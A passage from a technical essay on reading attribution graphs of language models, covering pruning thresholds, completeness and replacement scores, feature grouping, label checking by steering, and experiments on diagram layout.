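| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

On this prompt, at least, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 4 points, while pruning it from 55 to 27, which makes the drawing small enough to take in at a glance, lowers it by 12.

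The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes in different setups. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, which uses Gemma-2 2B with a separate transcoder for each layer, reports graphs of about 585 features at a threshold of 0.7 and 40 to 80 at 0.4. The 585 features are more than 20 times the 27 nodes in the table above. Differences in models and prompts may explain some of the gap, but per-layer transcoders also tend to repeat a feature across successive layers, which spreads the influence over more nodes. Readers therefore need to know which components a threshold applies to in order to interpret it.

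On that paper's two-step questions about capitals, pruning at 0.4 left at least one feature for the intermediate place in 99 of 100 graphs. The remaining graph had none, so an auditor who saw only that graph might conclude that the model had skipped the step, when the feature may have fallen below the threshold.

*ADAG* instead keeps every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the traced output, regardless of the total. The size of the graph then varies from prompt to prompt, but equally important neurons are treated the same. As written, the rule uses the signed contribution, so it would drop a neuron that strongly suppresses the traced output. An auditor who sees no suppression in the graph should check whether the rule removed such neurons before concluding that there were none.

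In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured how much the surviving edges depend on the pruning settings by pruning each graph at nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On Gemma-2 2B, two prunings of the same graph shared on average only about a third of their combined edges. Two investigators could therefore choose different but defensible thresholds for the same graph and publish circuits whose edges mostly differ.

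Parekh's remedy is to score each edge by the fraction of settings under which it survives:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\!\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right],$$

where $B$ is now the number of settings and $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges left by setting $b$. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Those that survive at least half are alternatives worth reporting, and the rest count as noise. In an analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges were in the core and 73% were noise.

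The settings have to be strict in different ways. For example, one could be strict on nodes and lenient on edges, and another the reverse. If an auditor only tightens a single threshold, each view contains the next, so the edges that survive in every view are just the edges of the strictest one. The scores also depend on which settings the investigator tries, so a high score means only that an edge is robust to those settings.

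### One large feature against many small ones

Ranking features one at a time works badly when several features have similar effects. Suppose one feature accounts for 40% of the influence on the output and twelve similar features account for 5% each. A 40% cutoff keeps only the first. The reader sees a single box and concludes that it drives the answer, although the other twelve together account for 60%.

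Grouping before pruning reverses the result. The twelve features become one supernode with 60% of the influence, which ranks above the single feature, so a drawing with room for one box shows the group. This requires a small change to the pruning rule. The published rule for nodes keeps their total influence at or below the threshold, so at 0.4 it would reject the group and leave the drawing empty. A rule for groups should include the item that crosses the threshold, as the published rule for edges already does.

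A looser cut only partly solves the problem. At 0.6, the algorithm keeps the large feature and four of the twelve smaller ones, but the choice of which four is arbitrary because all twelve are equal. A floor like the one in *ADAG* would treat the twelve alike, but it would keep all of them if set at 4% and none if set at 6%.

The numbers are extreme, but features often share a role in this way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some of the contexts. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder can therefore explain more of the model but make this problem worse, since it may divide one role among more features, each with a smaller share.

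Adding up the twelve shares is correct only if the features act in parallel. If some of them feed into others, a path through two of them counts twice, and the group's true influence is below 60%. Software should therefore merge the features and then recalculate the influence.

Nobody can group thousands of features by hand before pruning, so a sensible compromise is to prune lightly, group what is left, and then prune the groups. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* suggests that this is practical. On 15 graphs, its pipeline put an average of about 27 features into 7.1 groups when given only the 50 most influential features, and 208 features into 8.3 groups when given every feature in the pruned graph. Most of the weaker features joined existing groups. Pruning those graphs heavily would have lost few roles, but it could have badly distorted how much weight each role seemed to carry. Keeping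 the extra features is also cheap, at about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features compared with 5 cents for a heavily pruned one.

### Completeness, replacement and error nodes

Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Completeness looks at one step at a time. For each node $t$ that has incoming arrows, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Completeness is the average of the explained shares, weighted by influence:

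$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t \phi_t \,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t \phi_t},$$

with each output counted at its probability. Replacement looks at whole paths. It is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the tokens of the prompt. In terms of the backward walk, it is the chance that the walk ends at a token rather than at an error node.

Before pruning, the small "Austin" graph has a completeness score of 0.92 and a replacement score of 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so the scores fall to 0.84 and 0.65 after pruning. Both scores would be 1 if they were calculated from only the remaining nodes and edges.

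Replacement is the stricter score because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error nodes, a two-step path would avoid them 64% of the time and a four-step path only 41%. This probably explains why, in Ameisen and colleagues' results for a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders scored almost the same on completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but differed widely on replacement (0.61 and 0.37). Completeness is more useful to an auditor checking what feeds one node, and replacement to one following a chain from prompt to answer.

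Published scores with these names may measure different things. Neuronpedia's two scores for a subgraph count only the features the user has grouped, according to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The same model and prompt therefore score lower when the user groups fewer features. A completeness score of 0.6 could result from a poor transcoder, heavy pruning or an investigator who stopped grouping features early.

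*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, separates some of these causes by reporting the unexplained share of a target feature's activity before and after pruning. On the generator FLUX.1[dev], the share averaged 25.1% before pruning and 27.7% after, so pruning caused little of the gap. On another generator, SD3.5-medium, the average was about 60% even before pruning. But in 45 of the 80 graphs there, the target feature had fewer than two units of activity to explain, so a gap of less than one unit looked like a large failure. In the other 35 graphs, the median unexplained share was 26.5%. When a target feature is only weakly active, the investigator should report the unexplained amount as well as the percentage.

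Error nodes should stay in the drawing whenever a displayed box gets substantial input from them, even if they rank below the pruning threshold. They should have their own shape, like the triangles that mark attention units in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, and no descriptive label, since nobody knows what they represent. Input from removed features needs a different mark, perhaps a short stub on the box with the missing percentage beside it. The auditor can recover that input by loosening the threshold, but can't learn what an error node represents by changing any setting.

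### Smaller graphs from better components

Cross-layer transcoders make the graph smaller, so pruning matters less, but training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. An outside auditor may not have a transcoder for the model they are auditing.

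Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the training by using the model's own neurons. Earlier work measured each MLP's output after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the activity just before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think the earlier choice of measurement partly explains why researchers had mostly assumed that neuron circuits would be too large. They then replaced the usual method of scoring neurons with one that holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed and needs only a single backward pass.

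They tested circuits on grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activity and measured the gap $m$ between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

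where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full effect. About 200 neurons came close to that.

They also report a completeness score, but it means almost the opposite of the one above. It measures how much of the effect remains when they average out the circuit and leave everything else running, so the best value is 0. A reader who confuses the two definitions will mistake a good neuron circuit for a bad one.

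Neuron graphs also need no error nodes, but it is less settled whether people can read them as easily. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on all their measures, including interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used only neurons above an activation threshold, and that nobody had swapped neurons into the same tracing method. Their objection is fair about size, but their own benchmark measures how few neurons can control an output, not whether a person can work out what each one does.

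In their graph of the Dallas question, the automatic cut still left 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but the other 234 had also passed the cut. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

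The number of edges is a bigger obstacle. On the grammar task, a circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A circuit with relatively few nodes can therefore still have far too many edges for anyone to trace a path through it.

A more radical option is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero, so that there are fewer connections to draw. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one such model from OpenAI. Its circuits may be useful for learning how a mechanism can work, but an auditor judging a deployed model can't assume that the deployed model uses the same mechanism.

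### Whether small circuits stay faithful

To check whether a pruned circuit matches the model, someone has to disable the rest of the model and see whether the behaviour remains, because a graph score can't show this. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses this test to decide how much to prune. It ranks the edges, then searches for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance on the task, trying sizes from a single edge up to 5% of all edges. The circuit's size then depends on a stated performance standard, which is easier to defend to an auditor than a threshold chosen for how the diagram looks.

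A method can score well on a standard benchmark even if its small circuits are poor. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, examine the main score of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which averages faithfulness over circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's components to all of them. Half of that range is circuits containing more than half of the model, and a random ranking of components gets about 0.25 from this half alone, because its faithfulness must reach 1 once every component is included. The score also has no upper limit, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Their own method leads the public ranking with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 indicates circuits that exaggerate the model's preference.

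They propose a second score, compactness, which is how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the components therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. This makes compactness much more relevant to diagrams, since only the smallest circuits are candidates for drawing.

Their method also suits an explorer with a slider for circuit size. At each training step, it picks a random size $k$, largely replaces the activity outside the top $k$ components with activity from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. A single ranking therefore has to work at every size, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. With its standard settings, the method scored best on the benchmark's measure for every type of component. However, it sometimes scored slightly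 below an older gradient method on compactness, so good performance across all sizes doesn't guarantee the best small circuit.

The evidence on pruned attribution graphs is more limited. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the core circuit's nodes with activity from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the new answer as replacing every node kept under at least one pruning setting. Replacing an equal number of random nodes from the graph moved it 20% as far. Replacing nodes matched to the core for influence moved it only about 5% as far, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence is a good guide to importance. In a separate analysis, an edge's stability correlated only weakly with the estimated effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.29). All of these tests used short factual prompts and models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

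Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers disable the rest of the model. Researchers can set a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt, and each choice disturbs the model differently. A claim that a circuit is 90% faithful is therefore incomplete without the task and the method of removal.

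### What the caption should record

A reader can't reconstruct any of this from the boxes and arrows, so the investigator should put four facts in the caption:

- **The threshold.** This means both the node and the edge threshold, with the type of component and the outputs traced. A limit on how many nodes the software explored belongs here too.
- **The share of influence kept.** Replacement is the best single figure for a diagram about paths, as long as the calculation counts removed nodes as missing.
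- **The error share.** This is the influence that starts at error nodes in the graph before pruning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) already computes a similar total for each pruned graph, as one of the signals a classifier uses to detect faulty reasoning steps.
- **The largest item removed.** The investigator should measure this after grouping. In the example with twelve similar features, the largest single feature removed carries a harmless-looking 5%, while the largest group removed carries 60%.

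For the small "Austin" graph, the caption could read:

> This graph was traced from "Austin" with a cross-layer transcoder, using a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.98. Of the influence on the output, 65% goes back to words shown here, 20% starts at error nodes, and 15% comes through removed features. The largest group removed was "capital" (15%).

The three percentages add up to 100, so a reader can see how much is missing and why. A reader who saw only the threshold might have thought that just a fifth was missing.

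Software could fill in most of this automatically, but current files may omit even the threshold. Neuronpedia's graph format has a field for the node threshold, but the field is optional, so one investigator can pass a graph to another without any record of how it was pruned.

A schematic's caption needs one more line, because a person has removed boxes in addition to those the software removed. If the investigator left out the features that identify an addition problem as mathematics, for example, the caption should name them and give their combined influence. The auditor can then tell which connections fell below the threshold and which the investigator left out as uninteresting.

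## Grouping and naming the features

The features that survive pruning are usually too numerous and too specific to read one by one, so investigators group them into supernodes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital" in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", each responding to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers drew them as one box.

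An auditor who reads that box relies on someone else's decisions about which features belong together and what to call them. The auditor can't tell from the drawing if either decision is wrong.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues put features in a supernode when they share something relevant to their role on the prompt, such as the contexts in which they activate, the tokens they respond to or promote, or the nodes they connect to. The researchers also generally want a supernode's features to promote one another and to push each later node in the same direction.

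The last two criteria matter because grouping features removes the arrows between them from the diagram. The reader loses little if the features reinforce one another, but if one suppresses another, the group hides a competition that may be exactly what the auditor wants to know about.

The right way to group features depends on the claim the diagram is meant to support. In the researchers' diagram for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the box labeled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" contains features for the name "Michael", features for other famous people, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. This grouping is reasonable for showing that information about the person and information about the word "sport" reach the answer by separate routes, but not for showing that the model distinguishes Jordan from other athletes, because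 the features that could settle that question are all inside the one box. An auditor using an existing diagram to check a new claim should therefore look at the individual features in each box first, and may have to regroup them.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their output directions or on their connections, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed. They call manual grouping labour-intensive and think it probably loses information. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

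*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* estimates that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, based on Lindsey and colleagues' estimate for trained users. At that rate, one person would need 25 to 50 working weeks to annotate a thousand graphs, so manual grouping is too slow for an auditor who wants to survey a model's behaviour instead of studying a few prompts.

### When members cancel out

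Once the groups exist, software has to turn many arrows between features into one arrow between boxes. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues use

$$W_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t},$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the rescaled weight of the arrow from $s$ to $t$, and $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. In words, the software adds up the arrows from the source group into each member of the target group, then averages over those members. Members that get most of their input from inside their own group count for less, since they reveal little about what feeds the group as a whole.

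A bad group misleads readers when the drawing adds its members' arrows together. Suppose (the numbers are invented, and the rescaling is left out) that a box called "southern states" has two members. One sends an arrow of weight +3 to "say Austin" and the other sends an arrow of −2.5. Removing the first feature would lower the input to "say Austin" by 3, and removing the second would raise it by 2.5. But the drawing shows a single faint arrow of +0.5, so a reader will conclude that southern states hardly matter to the answer. If the drawing also hides arrows weaker than 1, the reader will see no connection at all.

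The best remedy is usually to split the box in two, since a feature that promotes an answer and one that suppresses it rarely play the same role. If the investigator has a reason to keep them together, the arrow should show both totals, +3 and −2.5. Software could also flag such arrows by dividing the absolute value of the net weight by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that ratio is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. If all the features pushed the same way, it would be 100%.

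Grouping can also create a loop in a diagram of a loop-free graph. Copenhagen and Denmark features alternate in the per-layer "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" graph. If all the Copenhagen features go into one box and all the Denmark features into another, arrows run both ways between the boxes. The loop is a fair summary of what happens, but a reader can no longer tell which features came first.

### Clustering by causes and effects

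*ADAG* automates grouping by comparing what drives each feature and what the feature affects. It was designed for a model's own neurons but works with other kinds of feature. For each feature $f$ with activation $m_f$, it computes an "attribution profile" made of two lists:

$$\text{in}_i(f) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m_f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j(f) = m_f \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m_f}.$$

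The first list estimates how much each prompt token $x_i$ contributes to the feature's activation. The second estimates how much the feature contributes to the score $y_j$ of each candidate next token.

A feature's label is usually based on the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes, but this evidence can miss distant causes and effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers.

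To compare two features, *ADAG* takes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It sets negative values to zero, which leaves an input similarity $a$ and an output similarity $b$, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This mean is zero if either similarity is zero. Suppose the same tokens drive both "southern states" features, so that $a = 0.9$, and that "Austin" is the only output the researcher traced. If one feature contributes +3 to "Austin" and the other contributes −2.5, the similarity of their contributions is −1, which becomes 0. Then $S = 0$, and there is no direct reason to put the two features in the same box. *ADAG* averages these scores over all the prompts on which both features appear, then runs a standard clustering algorithm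 on the averages.

The penalty works well on the measure its designers chose, the share of pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every traced output. On a set of questions about state capitals, that share was 0.1% with 16 groups, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a common clustering method. With 64 groups, it was 0.0%, compared with 10.3% for k-means.

But pairs that conflict on only one output can still end up in the same group. By default, *ADAG* traces the five most likely outputs. If one feature contributes +3 to "Austin" and the other −2.5, but both contribute +2 to each of the other four tokens, their output similarity is 0.36 and $S$ is 0.51. The two could well be grouped together, and they would not be included as a conflict in the 0.0% figure. The profile also covers effects on the final output, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' criterion concerns effects on the boxes in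 between. For both reasons, the signs of the arrows are worth checking after clustering as well.

The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, and the groups do not separate cleanly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups, *ADAG*'s groups scored 0.07 when there were 16 of them and 0.19 when there were 64. These scores are low, though better than those of most alternatives, which suggests that many features sit between groups and that the choice of which features share a box is partly arbitrary.

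### Probing features with new prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test how each feature behaves on a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five of these "probes", such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software records which token activates each feature most on each probe and applies fixed rules to the pattern.

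For example, one feature is most active on "is" in the original prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it is most active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the software names it "Say (capital)".

The rules sort features into four roles. A feature that always peaks on the same meaningful word is a detector for that word, and one that peaks on several related words represents a concept. A feature in a later layer that peaks on function words gets a "Say" label based on the nearest meaningful word within seven tokens. A feature with diffuse activity represents a relationship. Features with the same role and name then form a supernode.

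An auditor can trace any assignment back to the threshold that produced it, which isn't possible with a language model's judgement. The thresholds also seem fairly robust, since moving any one of the main cut-offs by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. However, the list of function words is English, and Birardi and Paulo found that it did not carry over cleanly to French.

On the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A person who annotated the same graph on Neuronpedia had put 21 features into five groups. The automatic version accounts for more of the graph (a replacement score of 0.53 against 0.30), as expected with over 20 times as many features, but the auditor also has that many more features to check.

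### Asking a language model to group the features

The third approach is the simplest. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Using these descriptions, the model proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups.

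The instructions contain much of what a human annotator would know. For example, the model must put features that represent Texas, features that promote the word "Texas", and features that suppress that word in separate groups. The model also uses the prompt to decide how fine the groups should be. On the Dallas question, it may group features for the surrounding states together but keep those for Texas separate.

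However, the model is not given the graph, including each feature's layer, token position and arrows. It therefore cannot detect that two "southern states" features push "Austin" in opposite directions unless their descriptions reveal it. This method needs a separate check of signs more than the other two do.

Its advantage is that it is practical to use on a large scale. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model pick ten for human review, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had groups about rivers although the prompt never mentioned water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning ahead, and a person had to review only ten of the 1,000 graphs to find it.

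### How good the labels are

*ADAG* scores a label by giving it to a second model along with some prompts. From these alone, the second model predicts which tokens drive the group, or which next tokens the group promotes and suppresses. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values, so a perfect label would get 1.

An expert and a language model each labeled eight groups of features that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. The expert's labels scored slightly higher on average for inputs (0.779 versus 0.774), while the model's scored higher for outputs (0.812 versus 0.648). This is a change from 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

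The comparison is biased towards the machine, though, because it wrote 20 candidate labels for each group and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on this same test. Going from 5 candidates to 20 improved the input scores substantially. There was also only one annotator, and the machine clearly failed on some groups, which the averages don't show. On the inputs to the "say Austin" group, for example, the expert scored 0.665 and the machine 0.437.

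*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* compared its groups with human-made groups on 15 annotated graphs for Gemma-2 2B. In the feature test, a judge model reads a description of a group and picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of that group. In the text test, the judge picks which five of ten passages activate members of the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
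|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's lead over people on the feature test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test measures how well a group's description matches a member's. A person who groups two features because they feed the same node will score badly on this test even if the group is a good one. The pipeline and people score nearly the same on the text test, which is less circular.

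The feature test also draws its wrong options from features left ungrouped. When the pipeline processes the whole graph, these features are mostly irrelevant and easy to rule out, which probably explains some of the rise from 80.8% to 93.4%. A language model wrote the descriptions for both the human and machine groups, so the test compares how people and machines group features, not how well they name the groups.

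The test on questions about capitals is more informative, because that task has a known answer. The pipeline recovered the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions. In two of the three failures, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline failed to group. This is a strong result, but the intermediate step was always the name of a place, and features for places are among the easiest to describe.

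The pipeline had much more trouble with arithmetic. Earlier work had shown that models add numbers along parallel routes, one for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a model classify the resulting 1,885 group names. Only 12 described a step in the arithmetic. One group for 60 + 90, for example, was named "year digits". About two thirds of the names described surface features of the prompt, such as "plus sign", and most of the rest described outputting a number.

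Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the arithmetic groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group called "plus sign" can be coherent, and a judge can easily pick out its members, even if the name doesn't explain anything about how the model adds. High scores show that a group contains similar features, but not that the groups divide the computation in a useful way.

All of these scores come from models judging labels. No person used the labels to answer a question about a graph, and a model's ability to match labels to examples doesn't show whether a person could. Studies of machine-written summaries, by contrast, have tested people directly.

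### Checking a label by steering

A more direct check is to intervene on the group and see whether the model behaves as the label implies. *ADAG* did this for Llama 3.1 8B on the Dallas question, where the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. This matches the label, since the model still had the state but no longer gave its capital.

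The label "not[southern capitals]" did less well. A group with this label should suppress the capitals of southern states. Switching it off on a question about Texas raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. If the label were right in general, switching the group off on a similar question about Georgia should have made "Atlanta" more likely. Instead, the probability of "Atlanta" was 26.6%, lower than the 33.6% it had when several other groups were switched off. An auditor who had seen only the Texas result would have accepted the label.

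*ADAG* also studied a prompt in which a user in a hurry has five pills left and can't remember which to take. The model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, such as taking all five. The researchers switched each group of neurons off, then doubled its activation, and had a model judge 50 replies each time. Without either change, 28% of the replies were harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies when off | Harmful replies when doubled |
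|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the results. The fourth seems backwards, because turning off a group that deflects unsafe requests should make harmful replies more common, but it stopped them altogether. The fifth is also hard to reconcile with the results, because removing the "unsafe framing" doubled the rate of harmful replies.

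The correlations had suggested the opposite. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, the model gave harmful advice less often when "medication safety deflection" contributed more, which fits the label. An auditor with only the graphs and labels would have had good reason to believe it. One possible explanation is that some of these groups have a more general function than their labels suggest. The researchers suspect that "urgent medication reminders", for example, is responsible for following instructions in general.

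Birardi and Paulo use a stricter test, in which the intervention must produce a specific new answer. They suppress the groups for one state and amplify the groups for another, then check whether the model names the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the 49 other states as the starting point, their automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human annotator's groups for 38. The same number of random features from the same layers succeeded for none.

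The best evidence that the names matter comes from another control, in which the researchers kept the human annotator's features but shuffled the labels. The swap then failed for all 49 states. In both versions, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths for each state and counted the best result, so luck can't explain the difference.

Tests of the human groups also amplified far fewer features, an average of 4 per attempt compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. A group with a handful of features that passes the test is more useful to an auditor than one with dozens, because the auditor can read every feature in it. However, the test covered only the human labels for Texas, because the features for the other states came from the automatic method.

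Results varied more in other tests. The automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, 77.8% on questions about which author created a character, and only 18.9% on questions about painters. Some failures show what is wrong with a label. When the researchers tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features seem to stand for cities in Kansas in general.

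The most important rule these experiments suggest for judging a steering result is to give little weight to suppression alone. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Switching off the Texas box and seeing the model stop saying "Austin" is therefore weak evidence for the label, while replacing Texas with California and seeing the model say "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence.

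A failed test isn't conclusive either, because the effect depends on how many features the group contains. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group has one feature and the "say D_" group has six. Reversing the sign of "say _A" barely changed the output, but a reversal five times as strong did change it. Investigators should report the strengths they tried. They should also report the layers they tried, since Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

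Even a successful experiment can lead readers to the wrong explanation. When the same researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. These results support the claim that the features affect the last digit, but they don't establish how. If the model had simply added the remaining digit to itself, the first answer would end in 8, as it did, but the second would end in 2.

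Steering a whole box also can't reveal members that cancel each other out. Switching off the "southern states" box changes the input to "say Austin" by only 0.5, so the test would make the box seem unimportant. The investigator should steer the promoting and suppressing members separately, and ideally repeat the test on half of a large group to check that one feature isn't producing the whole effect.

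### Showing the groups to a reader

If the groups are sound, the investigator can either replace each group with a single box, as in a schematic, or leave every feature visible and mark which ones belong together. Experiments on how to draw groups mostly concern the second option.

Jianu, Rusu and colleagues (2014), in *How to Display Group Information on Node-Link Diagrams*, tested it on 788 people online. The graph showed about 850 books in 26 groups, with a line between two books if customers had bought both. Each person saw one of four designs:

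- coloured nodes, with nothing else added;
- LineSets, which thread a coloured curve through the members of each group;
- BubbleSets, which draw a coloured outline around the members, with thin bridges to any that are far away;
- GMap, which fills the background like a map, with each group as one or more labelled "countries".

BubbleSets worked best for judging whether two books were in the same group. But adding a layer of group information made people about 25% less accurate at tasks that involved the network itself, such as tracing a path. An explorer should therefore let the auditor turn group outlines on to check membership and off to follow arrows. Plain coloured nodes are a sensible default for path questions.

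GMap's large labels helped people remember where things were. After about five minutes, Jianu and colleagues asked participants to find three books again without the search tool, and those with the map did better. The same effect could help an auditor who returns to a graph several times. It could also make a wrong label harder to forget, though the experiment didn't test that.

The study's conditions were quite different from those of auditing. Its links had no direction, sign or strength, its groups never overlapped, and people had between 2 and 45 seconds per task. An algorithm grouped the books by their links, so members of a group tended to be neighbours. By contrast, the members of a supernode can be spread over many layers and token positions, so an outline around them may have to wind across half the drawing.

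A box that replaces its members avoids this clutter, and the 25% penalty doesn't apply to it, but the reader can no longer see what is inside. The box should at least show how many features it contains, and clicking it should list them with the text that activates each one. An auditor of the Michael Jordan graph would use this list to discover the feature that responds most strongly to "synergy".

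## Arranging the nodes: what layout experiments found

Moving the boxes in a circuit diagram doesn't change the graph, but some arrangements are much easier to read than others. Researchers in graph drawing, the field that designs algorithms for laying out diagrams, have long had rules for this, such as avoiding lines that cross. Most of the rules started as designers' intuitions. Since the 1990s, experimenters have tested them on people, usually by showing a node-link diagram (points or boxes joined by lines), highlighting two nodes and asking how many steps apart they are.

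Most diagrams in these experiments are small, with few lines and no arrowheads, so the results apply much better to a schematic than to a full attribution graph.

### Which crossings matter

*Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (Purchase, 1997) compared five layout properties. Fifty-five computer science students answered questions about ten drawings of one graph with 16 nodes and 28 edges. Each property had two drawings, one that should be easy to read and one that should be hard, and Purchase kept the other four properties within a middle range. For each drawing, the students gave the length of the shortest path between two nodes, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would cut all paths between two nodes, and the smallest number of edges whose removal would do the same.

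| Property | Errors, easy version | Errors, hard version | Seconds, easy version | Seconds, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few crossings | 0.29 | 0.80 | 66 | 140 |
| Few bends in the edges | 0.24 | 0.53 | 67 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 0.29 | 0.31 | 56 | 68 |
| Wide angles between edges at a node | 0.36 | 0.38 | 77 | 68 |
| Alignment to a grid | 0.36 | 0.36 | 71 | 77 |

Errors are the average number out of three questions, and times are totals for all three. Crossings had by far the largest effect, doubling the time and nearly tripling the errors. Bends significantly increased errors, and symmetry significantly reduced time. The last two properties had no significant effect.

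The ranking is less general than the paper's title suggests. Purchase measured each property on its own scale and warns that the scales can't be compared, so the drawing with many crossings may have been a more extreme case than the drawing with many bends. Purchase also found that crossings were worse than the other problems only when a drawing had a lot of crossings.

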